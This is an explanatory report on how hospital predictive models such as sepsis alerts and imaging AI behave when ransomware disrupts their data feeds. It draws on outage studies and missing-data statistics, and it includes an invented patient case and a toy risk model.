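# How clinical AI should behave when its data feeds are compromised or missing

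## Background: what clinical models read and how ransomware reaches it

A clinical decision-support model is software that turns patient data into a risk score, alert, reading or recommendation for a clinician. Hospitals run these models on data that arrive automatically, such as heart rates from monitors, laboratory results, radiology scans, and notes typed by doctors and nurses. A data feed is the automatic flow of one kind of data from its source system to the model. Ransomware, criminal software that locks an organisation out of its own computers, can stop or delay a feed, and an intruder with the same access could alter the values in it. The model may still produce output when this happens, so the hospital needs to know how the model should behave and how staff should respond.

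In 2024, 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic health record, up from 66% in 2023, according to an analysis of American Hospital Association survey data by ASTP/ONC, the US government's office for health information technology. The most common use was to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness. Four in five hospitals with these tools got at least some of them from their record vendor, so a failure of the record is likely to disable those models too.

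### Three types of model

Sepsis alerts draw on the widest range of data. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. The best-known alert is the Epic Sepsis Model, from the US records company Epic Systems. According to company figures reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), 731 hospitals were using its second version in August 2025. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's inputs as age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' charted assessments, medicines given, procedures and earlier use of the hospital. Every 15 minutes the software computes a score from 0 to 100 for each adult in the hospital.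 If the hospital has switched alerts on, staff receive one when the score passes a threshold.

Four measures describe how well such a score works. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match how often the condition occurs. For example, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have it.

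At four US health systems, Wong and colleagues set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the positive predictive value was between 13% and 26%. So in normal operation, four in ten cases did not reach the threshold before sepsis began, and roughly three-quarters or more of the flagged patients did not have sepsis. The score is also not a probability, since a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk at the hospitals Dutta and colleagues studied. Neither team tested how the score behaves when a data feed is cut.

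An imaging reader takes only scans as input. Radiology accounts for 1,039 of the more than 1,300 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026). The stroke centre in *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* used a cloud service that checks each head scan for bleeding as soon as the scanner has finished. Other products work inside the hospital's image archive. Many of these tools move suspicious scans up the radiologist's worklist. In one deployment that *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites, the median time to detection of a brain bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19. If the archive or the internet connection fails, the scans presumably return to the ordinary queue.

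A language model that summarises clinical notes reads text. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* reports that free text makes up about 80% of the records doctors use at Imperial College Healthcare in London, where a team built such a model with OpenAI's GPT-4. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* describes a blinded comparison in a Dutch hospital, where eight clinicians rated 292 machine-written summaries about as correct as the physicians' own but less complete. That comparison took place in routine conditions. An attack that removes some of the notes adds a harder problem, because a missing note shortens the text without leaving a blank field.

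### The path of one blood result

Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, and doctors measure it in patients with a suspected infection to judge how ill they are. Laboratories usually treat values up to about 2 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) as normal. A lactate result passes through several steps between the blood draw and the sepsis model.

A clinician orders a test in the electronic health record, and the laboratory matches the order to a labelled tube. When the record is unavailable, clinicians order on paper. *The Downtime Menace* (Buchinger and Pelch, 2024) recounts that after the 2020 attack on the University of Vermont Medical Center, paper requisitions arrived without a collection time, a patient identifier or a location. Even a correct result is a poor input to a model if it has no collection time, because its age is unknown.

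The analyser then measures the sample, and this is the most robust step in the path. Vermont's analysers had their own hardware and kept working. The hospital's pathologists told Paxton (2021) that the clinical laboratory's biggest problem was getting results back to the people who had ordered them.

The number passes from the analyser to the laboratory information system, the software in which staff check results before release. *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* describes checks against normal ranges, danger limits and the patient's previous result. If the connection to the analyser fails, staff have to copy numbers by hand, and they make errors. Some inputs disappear altogether. Buchinger and Pelch noted that Vermont lost its automatic flags for dangerous values, along with figures that the laboratory calculates, such as estimated kidney function. A model that uses estimated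 kidney function would have been missing that input, even though the analyser could still measure the substance used to calculate it.

Next, an interface carries the result to the health record as a message in a standard format, HL7. This step can garble a result even without an attack. Luu, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of laboratory data transmission between two healthcare institutions*, set up the same simulated patient at two US hospitals and followed nine tests. One hospital used different versions of HL7 for orders and results. The hospitals also used different units. For D-dimer, a marker of clotting, one reported 278.721 nanograms per millilitre and the other 0.368 micrograms. Software that ignored the units would treat the first result as several hundred times the second.

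US law makes the laboratory responsible for delivering results as far as the "final report destination", which Luu and colleagues describe as typically the first system downstream, such as the health record. On that reading, the rule does not cover the final transfer from the record to the model.

*DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) described how Stanford connected models to its live patient record. At set intervals, such as every 15 minutes, a program retrieves the list of patients on a unit and each patient's current values, runs the model and writes the score back into the record, where it can appear as a column in the patient list. A request can fail, and the table that matches live data to the training data can become outdated. Some hospitals have instead run models on a copy of the record that refreshes once a day, so the inputs may be many hours old even without an attack.

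### What ransomware takes, and what the hospital switches off

AMC PSO, a US patient-safety organisation, defines ransomware as malware that encrypts the files on a device, making them and the systems that rely on them unusable, so that attackers can demand payment to decrypt them. Attackers often obtain patient records as well. Ransomware attacks exposed the health information of 42 million patients in the United States between 2016 and 2021, according to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*. Hospitals also disconnect many systems themselves to stop the malware spreading or data leaving. The WannaCry attack affected at least 80 of England's 236 health service trusts, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017). The National Audit Office found that infections locked staff out of devices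 at 34 of these trusts. The other 46 were not infected, but were disrupted by precautions such as shutting down email and other systems. When attackers reached Ireland's health service in 2021, managers switched off every system, according to PwC's review (2021). The malware had itself encrypted 80% of the systems, according to HHS, the US health department.

A count of infected machines will therefore often understate how many feeds a model has lost. One advantage of losing a feed to a deliberate disconnection, rather than to malware, is that somebody knows when it happened and can tell whoever runs the model.

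Attacks can reach most clinical data feeds. In *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries and found attacks that had removed health records, patient monitoring, digital radiology and computerised laboratory services.

### Missing, stale and tampered inputs

A missing input is a value the model expects but does not have, and software can treat it as a normal value. At the hospitals in the study by Dutta and colleagues, the sepsis model accepted a blank in almost every field, but it replaced a blank for oxygen delivery with "room air". When the charting feed is working, that is a fair guess, since nurses have little reason to chart oxygen for a patient who isn't receiving any. If the feed has failed, the model could treat a patient on high-flow oxygen as one who needs none.

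A stale input was once correct but is now too old to describe the patient. Unlike a missing input, it still supplies a number, and only checking the number's timestamp would reveal the problem.

A tampered input is one that someone has changed without authority. An intruder who changes 4.0 to 1.2 leaves the same number in the record as a technician who types 1.2 by mistake. But the intruder may choose a value that looks plausible and may change other values to match.

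### Why partial loss can be worse than total loss

Staff would find it hard to miss a total loss of data, because the record is down and no score appears. The hospital then enters downtime, the period in which staff follow backup procedures because they cannot use the record or the systems linked to it. A partial loss can go unnoticed. If the laboratory feed stops but heart rates keep arriving, the scoring program still produces a score every quarter-hour.

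Recovery can prolong this state, because hospitals bring systems back one at a time. The hospital in *When all computers shut down* regained its records and laboratory module before its image archive. Aller and Weiner described another hospital where access to the record's interfaces stayed restricted for nearly two months while technicians rebuilt servers and the vendor checked the data for corruption. AMC PSO warns that during recovery clinicians may try to use systems that nobody has yet cleared, which adds to the confusion over what is running and what is compromised.

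A model that runs on partial data can do more harm than one that has stopped. Clinicians who know the sepsis alert is off have to look for sepsis themselves, while a low score gives them a reason not to. This is an inference, since published accounts of hospital attacks contain little about predictive models, but ordinary malfunctions support it. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* reports that faults that suppress alerts can go unnoticed for long periods and that their causes often lie outside the alerting tool, for instance in a changed data code. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* describes a case in which the link that fills in the infusion rate on IV pumps began to fail after software upgrades. Inquiries into the upgrades made no progress until the pump data showed 80 to 90 failures over two months,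 and then more than 900 in two weeks. Nurses at those pumps could at least see an empty field, whereas a risk score computed without its laboratory values still appears as a complete number.

Epic found that scores from the first hour of a patient's evaluation varied too much if no blood count had come back, and it recommended discarding them. Wong and colleagues did so, which removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases from the analysis, depending on the site. Dutta and colleagues may have found a related dependence, as the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only the scores from before a clinician first ordered a lactate test. Some of the model's accuracy may therefore come from what clinicians do once they are already worried, such as ordering tests, and during downtime they write those orders on paper.

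Partial feeds can still be useful. A score based on live vital signs alone may well be better than no score, provided that someone has measured how it performs with only those inputs and that staff know which version they are looking at.

### An invented patient

Suppose a patient on a general ward has a lactate of 1.2 mmol/L at 01:00, well within the normal range. At 02:00 the laboratory feed stops, but vital signs still reach the record. By 08:00 the patient's heart rate is above 110 beats a minute and the true lactate is 4.0 mmol/L, a worrying level, but the model can't receive that result. It either still uses the 1.2 or has no lactate value at all, depending on how the developers built it. If an intruder has had access to the record, the lactate value in the model could also be one the intruder made up.

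## What documented hospital outages show

Researchers have studied what happens to patients when a hospital's computers go down, but they have written very little about the predictive models that ran on those computers. Outage studies are still relevant to cases like the invented patient's because they show which data disappear and for how long, which patients are harmed, and how staff share results during the outage.

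### The range of harms

Straw and colleagues assembled the widest collection of cases. They searched five databases for peer-reviewed accounts of real cyberattacks that affected care, and selected 59 studies from 16,829 results. Clinicians on the team identified 132 harms to patients in these studies. Because many harms are never reported in journals, the team also searched 3,408 health-related Reddit forums for the names of ransomware strains and similar terms. Of the 779 posts they found, 184 described harm to patients, bringing the total to 316.

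The review distinguishes two groups of patients at risk. The first has conditions whose outcome depends on treatment within minutes or hours, such as stroke, cardiac arrest, major trauma and sepsis. The second depends on digital systems for routine treatment and can deteriorate quickly without them. For instance, a person with diabetes may lose the use of a connected glucose sensor at home, become dangerously ill, and arrive at a hospital that is working on paper. Because sepsis is in the first group, a hospital that loses its sepsis alert in an outage does so when other delays already threaten the same patients.

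Some harms came from losing an automatic check. In one account, if staff missed an allergy at admission, they were unlikely to catch it later on the ward. Cancer doctors who lost their chemotherapy software had to reconstruct doses from memory. Another paper warned that intensive care units often rely on computers to calculate doses and interpret trends. Most of these tools are simpler than a risk model, but staff had come to depend on them in much the same way.

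One anonymous Reddit post alleged that a baby died after a monitor tracked the mother's heart rate and staff mistook it for the baby's. Fetal monitors sometimes pick up the mother's pulse even when no attack is under way. Still, this allegation is the review's closest example of a silent failure, in which a system appears to be working but gives wrong output.

These 316 harms can't be used to estimate how often an attack hurts patients. Straw and colleagues included only studies that reported effects on care, which would make harm look more common than it is. There was also no comparison group of similar hospitals that escaped attack, and 40 of the 59 studies were qualitative. Some harms also go unreported, which would lower the count. Staff usually report incidents through software that the attack has disabled, and some wrote on Reddit that they kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs.

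According to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*, nearly 75% of ransomware attacks on US hospitals between 2016 and 2021 affected patient care. That figure includes disruptions ranging from delayed appointments to the loss of the whole record.

### Deaths among patients already in hospital

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) gives the best estimate of the effect on deaths. It links a database of attacks on US hospitals to hospitals' claims to Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

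At each attacked hospital, the team compared the patients who were there when the attack began with patients who had arrived in the previous 35 days and left before it. This comparison alone would mislead, because patients still in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have already gone home. The team therefore measured the difference between the same two groups at hospitals without an attack and subtracted it. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the part of the difference that exists on an ordinary day. It relies on the assumption that, without the attack, the difference would have been the same at both sets of hospitals after adjusting for differences between patients.

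Neprash and colleagues found that an attack raised in-hospital mortality by 1.3 percentage points compared with matched hospitals in the same state. Average mortality in that sample was 3.7%, so the relative rise was 34%. Compared with hospitals attacked at least five weeks later, the rise was 1.4 points, or 38%. Both estimates amount to about one extra death for every 70 to 80 Medicare patients who were in the hospital when an attack began.

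The estimate is fairly imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% range of about 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points for the first comparison. It held steady when the team adjusted for the patients' ages, illnesses and reasons for admission. When they excluded two large attacks that had each hit several hospitals, the first estimate fell only slightly, to about 1.2 points, but with a quarter of the admissions gone it was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level. An increase in deaths is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain.

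Two other studies found no increase. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* describes how hospitals in England went back to paper notes and manual reporting of blood results during the 2017 attack. Mortality that week did not differ from the baseline. However, a researcher stopped the attack from spreading within a day, and the systems recovered fairly quickly. The other study, which Straw and colleagues discuss, compared whole years at a single trauma hospital, so its yearly averages could easily hide a few bad weeks.

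No one knows how many of the extra deaths are due to missing data, let alone to missing predictions. An attack can also disable telephones, pagers, drug cabinets and operating theatre software, and Medicare claims do not record whether the hospital had a sepsis alert or whether it was running. According to Straw and colleagues, Neprash's team found larger effects in intensive care and among patients with several illnesses. Those patients generate the most data, so the pattern is consistent with harm from lost information, but they are also the least able to tolerate any other kind of delay.

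### Effects on neighbouring hospitals

On 1 May 2021, ransomware infected a health system with four hospitals in San Diego County. The health system lost access to its electronic records, imaging systems and telemedicine for about four weeks. Clinicians wrote on paper, and ambulances took emergency patients elsewhere.

Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, examined where those patients went. They studied two nearby emergency departments, whose computers worked normally, and compared three four-week periods before, during and after the attack.

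| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals in four weeks | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment space (minutes) | 21 | 31 | 23 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
| Median time from arrival to head scan (minutes) | 19 | 18 | 20 |

The attack probably does not explain the whole increase. Daily visits stayed well above their earlier level after the attacked hospitals recovered, which suggests demand was rising anyway that spring. Patients with suspected stroke did not wait longer for a head scan, so the departments seem to have protected their most urgent patients while others waited longer or left.

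*Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024) examines cardiac arrests at the same two hospitals over the same twelve weeks. Among people whose hearts stopped outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% before the attack to 4.5% during it, then returned to about 41% afterward.

Those percentages represent 4 of 10 patients, 1 of 22 and 5 of 12. The numbers are so small that the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 74% for the first share and from 0.1% to 23% for the second. The difference between those two shares was statistically significant. But 4, 4 and 5 patients survived to leave hospital, and the survival rates did not differ significantly. The headline result depends on three patients treated during the attack who survived with poor brain function. Pham and colleagues suggested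 that longer ambulance journeys or crowding might explain that result, but they lacked complete data on transport times.

Larger studies suggest a milder effect on nearby hospitals. Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths among patients already in nearby hospitals when an attack began. *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (2024) covered disruptive attacks across California from 2014 to 2020. According to HealthDay's *Drop in ED visits, admissions seen in hospitals targeted by ransomware* (2024), the rise in emergency visits at nearby hospitals in that study peaked at 7% in the third week, about half the increase in San Diego. The San Diego attack hit a system that handled a quarter of the region's inpatients, so it was probably a severe case.

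Patients can go elsewhere only if another hospital is within reach. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack* (2024) found that the nearest hospital not under attack was four to seven times further from attacked rural hospitals than from attacked urban ones. In the first week, emergency visits fell by 10% at the rural hospitals and 19% at the urban ones. A rural hospital is therefore likely to treat a larger share of its usual emergency patients without its usual data than an urban hospital would.

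The San Diego figures also suggest a problem for predictive models at hospitals that have not been attacked. Confirmed strokes more than doubled while total visits rose by 15%, so stroke became nearly twice as common among patients in those two departments. A model that had learned the earlier frequency would probably have underestimated the risk. Researchers use the term "dataset shift" for a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it now receives. Here the shift would have occurred with every feed intact, so the hospital's technicians would have found no fault. In an earlier version of their paper, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated that attacks hit about 4% of US hospitals between 2016 and 2021, but that the spillover affected one in four hospital markets.

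### The order in which systems return

Ransomware locked every computer at Hillel Yaffe Medical Center, a 546-bed hospital in Israel, on 13 October 2021. Staff could not see which patients were on their wards. *When all computers shut down* describes the eight-week recovery in detail. Technicians built a new network, reinstalled each system from scratch, and checked each restored database for malware before anyone could use it. They started with the systems most important for treating patients.

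The last column of this table is an inference, because the account does not mention predictive models.

| Time after the attack | What returned | What it restored | What a model could have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| First days | Laptops with mobile access to Israel's national patient record, and Word templates | Patients' histories, printed notes and discharge letters | Nothing from the hospital's own feeds |
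| Week 1 | Laboratory system | Normal handling of tests inside the laboratory | Nothing, if it took its results from the hospital record |
| Week 2 | Admissions system and image archive | Patient registration, and storage and sharing of scans | Scans, for an imaging reader connected to the archive |
| Week 4 | Electronic health record, with histories from backups | Electronic charting and access to past notes | New vital signs, results and notes |
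| Week 8 | Email and intranet | Ordinary communication between staff | No new clinical data |

The paper's discussion lists the health record among the first functions to return, but its dated results, which are probably more reliable, put the record's return in week 4, after the image archive. On those dates, an AI that reads images could have restarted about two weeks before a sepsis model.

The laboratory kept working throughout but ran only critical tests. Porters or nurses brought it tubes with handwritten labels, and its staff reported results by telephone at first, then on printed sheets within a few days. Radiologists assessed scans from photographs that colleagues had taken with smartphones. Clinicians therefore still got some data, by routes that bypassed the record. If the invented patient had been on one of these wards, somebody would have phoned through the lactate of 4.0, but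 a model that was still running would have kept the 1.2.

On a normal day, a missing lactate result often means that nobody suspects the patient of having an infection. At Hillel Yaffe, where testing was restricted to critical tests, it could equally have meant that a senior doctor was rationing them. A model that had learned to lower its risk estimate when a test was missing would have been wrong to do so there.

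When the record came back online, it contained the histories from before the attack. Staff later scanned the paper notes into it. People can read a scanned page, but most risk models need a timestamped number in a particular field. Unless somebody also typed in the values, a model's input would have had a gap of about four weeks between the last measurement before the attack and the first one after it.

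The hospital became busier as its systems came back. Over the whole period, it performed an average of 143 operations a week, compared with 243 in the same weeks of 2019, and filled 64% of its beds, compared with 83%. The number of heart catheterisations hardly changed. The paper links the recovery to the return of the record, laboratory system and image archive. That is plausible, but public confidence and the backlog of postponed operations also changed from week to week, and these causes cannot be separated using one hospital's figures.

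### Partial losses

Some attacks remove one kind of data and leave the rest, and the clearest examples involve laboratories. In 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, which does blood tests for London hospitals. According to Straw and colleagues, reports attributed 170 incidents of harm to the attack, through cancelled transfusions and operations, along with one confirmed death. An attack on South Africa's National Health Laboratory Service had similar effects. Clinicians turned to Gmail and social media when they lost their usual means of communication. General surgery and kidney medicine had the most delayed diagnoses.

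Unlike Hillel Yaffe, a hospital whose laboratory supplier is under attack may still have a working health record, and a sepsis model in that record could keep producing scores. These accounts do not cover whether any model did so in London or South Africa.

Imaging can also fail separately. DysruptionHub's *Ransomware group claims attack on Missouri’s Cedar County Memorial Hospital* (2026) described an outage that disrupted records, image transfer and the routing of emergency patients. A ransomware group claimed responsibility, but the hospital had not confirmed ransomware as the cause. A small hospital that sends its scans elsewhere for reading can lose access to those readings while its scanner still works.

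Other attacks in 2026 caused outages of very different lengths. The University of New Mexico's health centre diverted ambulances on a Monday in October and had all its facilities working again by Wednesday (Greig, 2026, *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers*). The health system AnMed still had ten facilities closed after a week (Hughes, 2026, *10 AnMed facilities remain closed a week after cyberattack*). Luminis Health, which runs two hospitals in Maryland, needed about six weeks to restore everything (Boteler, 2026, *Luminis Health says systems are back online after cyberattack*).

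These durations leave different gaps in the data. After two days, many of the patients on the wards will have been there since before the attack, so their records will have a two-day gap in the middle. After four weeks, nearly everyone on the wards will have arrived during the outage, and the electronic record will contain little or nothing about their current illness. A model that looks for changes from a patient's earlier results would then compare today's values with those from a previous illness, or have nothing to compare them with.

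Public statements seldom give enough detail to work out which of a model's inputs were affected. *Cyber incident disrupts Luminis Health systems in Maryland* (DysruptionHub, 2026) reported disruption to the patient portal and virtual urgent care. *Luminis Health says MyChart systems back online after cyberattack* (Boteler, 2026) reported that when the portal came back a month later, the company had still not said which systems the attackers had targeted. *No ransom was paid in response to February cyberattack* (SuperTalk Mississippi, 2026) reported that officials confirmed in September that nobody had paid a ransom after the February attack that disrupted systems at the University of Mississippi Medical Center. The public has good reason to ask about ransoms and stolen data, but anyone who runs a model needs to know which feeds failed and when.

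### The missing evidence on predictive models

Straw and colleagues' review does not describe what a predictive model did during an attack. The review's list of lost systems ranges from anaesthetic machines to dictation software but includes no risk scores or imaging AI. The account of Hillel Yaffe doesn't mention them either, although it describes the hospital's software in some detail.

In November 2017, an update to the health record failed in a Swedish county with three emergency hospitals because the servers could not cope with the new version. The record was unavailable for 96 hours, about half of them unplanned. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* (Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms, 2019) uses staff workload measurements that happened to be under way at the time. The record included clinical decision support, which makes this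 outage slightly more relevant to clinical AI, but the paper does not report how that part behaved.

Results from three emergency departments suggest that a simple substitute for the electronic patient list can help during an outage. One department tracked its patients on a shared spreadsheet, another used a whiteboard, and the third had no replacement. Median length of stay rose by 76 minutes at the third department, compared with 19 minutes at one of the others and almost no change at the other. The departments also differed in size and in the extra staff they brought in, so the substitutes may not explain the difference.

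The Swedish record worked on and off for about 12 hours between the planned and unplanned parts of the outage. Wretborn and colleagues counted those hours as normal operation, which was reasonable for a study of crowding. Those hours would have been the most interesting ones for a study of predictive models, because the software could have been calculating scores from whatever data got through.

Evidence on models is probably so scarce for several reasons. Neprash's study covers attacks only through 2021, and predictive AI in hospital records has spread since then. A model's log of its inputs and scores may be on the same servers that the attackers encrypt. Staff writing orders by hand have no reason to record that a score was missing, and they may never have found out if a score they did see was wrong.

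Because of this gap, if a model did keep scoring during an attack after losing some of its data feeds, no one knows how much harm resulted, if any. Researchers have to estimate how a model performs without laboratory results by deliberately removing them in tests, and have to learn how clinicians respond from experiments and ordinary malfunctions. A hospital could start to fill the gap during its next outage by recording, outside the affected network, when each model last ran and which feeds it still had.

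## Missing and stale inputs

Many of the values a clinical model could use are blank even on an ordinary day. *Clinical Context Is More Important than Data Quantity* (Sim, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that 98.7% of 24,359 admissions at one South Korean hospital had no lactate result and 86% had no blood pH. Developers therefore build models to cope with gaps, and their methods work well as long as the gaps arise for the usual reasons. An attack on the laboratory system produces blanks that look the same in the record but have a different cause.

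### Three kinds of missingness

Statisticians classify missing data by cause, using a scheme Donald Rubin published in 1976. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (Gao, Albu and colleagues, 2025) gives a hospital example of each kind.

Data are missing completely at random when the chance of a gap has nothing to do with the patient, as when equipment fails unexpectedly. They are missing at random when the chance depends only on recorded information. For instance, intensive care units record the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score of consciousness, more often than other wards do, so knowing the ward accounts for the gaps. Despite the name, these gaps are not random in the everyday sense. Data are missing not at random when the chance depends on something unrecorded, such as the missing value itself, as a patient in severe pain may decline to rate it.

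Let R be 1 if a lactate result is present and 0 if it is missing, let L be the patient's true lactate, and let X be everything else in the record. If data are missing completely at random, the probability that R = 0 is constant. If they are missing at random, it varies only with X. If they are missing not at random, it still varies with L after accounting for X.

Filling in missing laboratory results can give an unbiased estimate of the average lactate on a ward if the results are missing completely at random and other patients still have theirs. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* uses a broken laboratory machine as its example of data missing completely at random, the mildest category, and concludes that filling in the gaps will then give unbiased estimates. A laboratory feed stopped by ransomware seems to belong in the same category, but during the outage no patient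 has a new result, and a doctor needs a prediction for one patient rather than a ward average.

The gaps may also stop being random as the outage goes on. If the laboratory rations tests, as Hillel Yaffe's did, patients who seem more ill are more likely to have results. In intensive care the reverse can be true. *Comparison of Imputation Strategies for Incomplete Electronic Health Data* notes that the sickest patients may be unable to undergo some tests, and that clinical data are rarely missing completely at random.

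### What models learn from an unordered test

A missing test result usually means that nobody ordered the test, usually because nobody was worried. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* gives the example of a family doctor's patients who have no cholesterol result. The doctor probably thought their risk of heart disease was too low to justify the test, so these patients are likely to do better than those who had one. Researchers call this informative missingness. The same article cites a study which found that, for many common laboratory tests, the time of the request predicted death within three years better than the result did.

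The effect can be very large. *Preserving Informative Presence* (Sim, Hahn et al., 2025) studied 6,039 stays on the general wards of Keimyung University Dongsan Hospital in South Korea. In 217 of them, the patient died, had a cardiac arrest or went to intensive care unexpectedly. Lactate was missing for 7% of these patients and more than 80% of the others. These figures imply that at most 0.3% of patients without a lactate result deteriorated, compared with about 15% or more of those with one.

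Sim and colleagues also trained two experimental models. One used age and five vital signs, and the other added a yes-or-no flag for whether anyone had ordered laboratory tests. The flag raised the AUROC from 0.831 to 0.849, although the model received no test results.

They mainly studied a commercial early-warning score developed by AITRICS, which employs several of them. If a value is missing, the score's software uses the patient's last result, or a standard normal value if there is no earlier result. When the researchers replaced those normal values with numbers drawn from around the average of the measured results, the score performed worse, and its AUROC fell from 0.918 to 0.883. Patients who later deteriorated scored about the same as before, but the average score of the others rose from 7.7 to 10.6 out of 100. The measured results came from patients whose doctors had been concerned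 enough to test them, so the new numbers made untested patients look sicker than they were.

On an ordinary day, "not measured, so probably normal" is a good rule for a model, because it relies on the judgement of the doctors and nurses who chose not to measure.

### How an outage breaks the rule

When the laboratory feed stops, new results are missing for every patient, including those whose doctors ordered the test urgently. The model cannot distinguish patients nobody thought to test from those whose results did not arrive. If the Keimyung wards had lost all lactate results, the group without one would have included every ward patient, 3.6% of whom deteriorated. That is more than ten times the rate the model would have learned to associate with a missing lactate.

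*Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) calls this kind of change a missingness shift and compares two probabilities that a model could estimate. For a patient with a fast heart rate and no lactate result, one is the risk given the heart rate and the fact that lactate is missing, and the other is the risk given the heart rate alone. The first uses more information and is more accurate while ordering habits stay the same. In an outage, the missing result no longer carries any information about the patient, so the second becomes the right estimate, and a model that learned the first will usually underestimate the risk. According to the paper, the distortion can be large enough to cancel whatever the model gained by using the missing results as information.

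Ordinary changes can cause the same problem. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data* (2022) calls it "generally dubious" to assume that data will keep going missing for the same reasons, especially in routinely collected health records. Gao and colleagues imagine a hospital that starts requiring nurses to tick a box for every routine check. After that change, a missing check would no longer suggest that the patient was stable.

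A missing input may affect few patients, but they are likely to be the ones who matter most. At the South Korean hospital with 24,359 admissions, only 321 had a lactate result. Losing that test would have left the model's inputs unchanged for almost 99% of patients, but the rest were those for whom somebody had thought lactate worth measuring.

### Filling the gap for the invented patient

A toy model with two inputs shows how this plays out for the invented patient, whose lactate rose from 1.2 to 4.0 mmol/L while the laboratory feed was down. The weights are made up for illustration:

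log-odds = −4 + 0.8 × lactate + 1 (if the heart rate exceeds 110)

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the risk, and the software converts them back to a risk with p = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). The software sends an alert when the risk reaches 20%. At 08:00 the patient's heart rate is above 110, so with the true lactate the log-odds are −4 + 3.2 + 1 = 0.2, which is a risk of 55%.

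| What the model uses for lactate at 08:00 | Log-odds | Risk | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True result, 4.0 | 0.2 | 55% | Yes |
| Last value carried forward, 1.2 | −2.04 | 11.5% | No |
| Average, 1.5 | −1.8 | 14% | No |
| Average, 1.5, with a missing-value indicator worth −0.7 | −2.5 | 7.6% | No |

With each substitute, the model misses the alert. When the heart rate is fast, it reaches 20% only once lactate rises slightly above 2.0, which is roughly the top of the normal range, so any normal value will suppress the alert.

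Carrying the last value forward is a sensible way to bridge the hours between routine tests, since a patient's lactate at 03:00 is probably close to what it was at 01:00. But if the lactate feed has failed, the software keeps using the 01:00 value for as long as the outage lasts. The score can still change because the heart rate feed is live. If the heart rate was below 110 at 01:00, the calculated risk has risen from 4.6% to 11.5% since then. A nurse who saw that change could reasonably think the model was working.

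Filling missing values with the average has some theoretical support, though it looks crude. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) attributes its popularity to a result by Josse and colleagues, who showed that simple filling followed by a sufficiently flexible model leads to correct predictions if there is enough data. A flexible model can learn, for example, that a lactate of exactly 1.5 nearly always means "not tested". *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* similarly filled some blanks with zeros, which the model could learn to treat as a separate group. The theory does not cover the invented patient, because it assumes that values go missing in use for the same reasons as in training. In live use, the COVID-19 model did not fill gaps, and staff saw "Missing Data" instead of a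 score if a value was missing.

A missing-value indicator is an extra input that equals 1 when the result is missing, which a flexible model would otherwise have to infer. In this example, the model has learned to subtract 0.7 from the log-odds when the indicator is 1, which roughly halves the odds. During an outage, the software would do this for every patient without a lactate result, even though a missing result would no longer be evidence of lower risk. The indicator is the most accurate of these methods on a normal day if tests are informative, and it gives the invented patient the lowest risk in the table.

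Model-based imputation estimates the missing value from the patient's other data. Regression imputation, for example, predicts lactate from inputs such as heart rate and blood pressure, so a fast heart rate would raise the estimate. An estimate above 2.0 could still trigger the alert. But such estimates tend to be closer to the average than real values are, and if the whole laboratory feed is down, the other blood results that would help predict lactate are missing too.

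Multiple imputation draws several plausible values instead of one and combines the results. For the invented patient, plausible lactates from 0.8 to 4.0 would give risks from 9% to 55%. That range is more informative than any single figure, but the software normally reports only the combined prediction.

*Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods in simulations and in data on lung surgery. It concluded that if hospitals will use a model on patients with missing values, developers should apply the same imputation method when they build the model and when they test it. Many published models do not follow this rule, so their reported performance can be misleading even before anything goes wrong.

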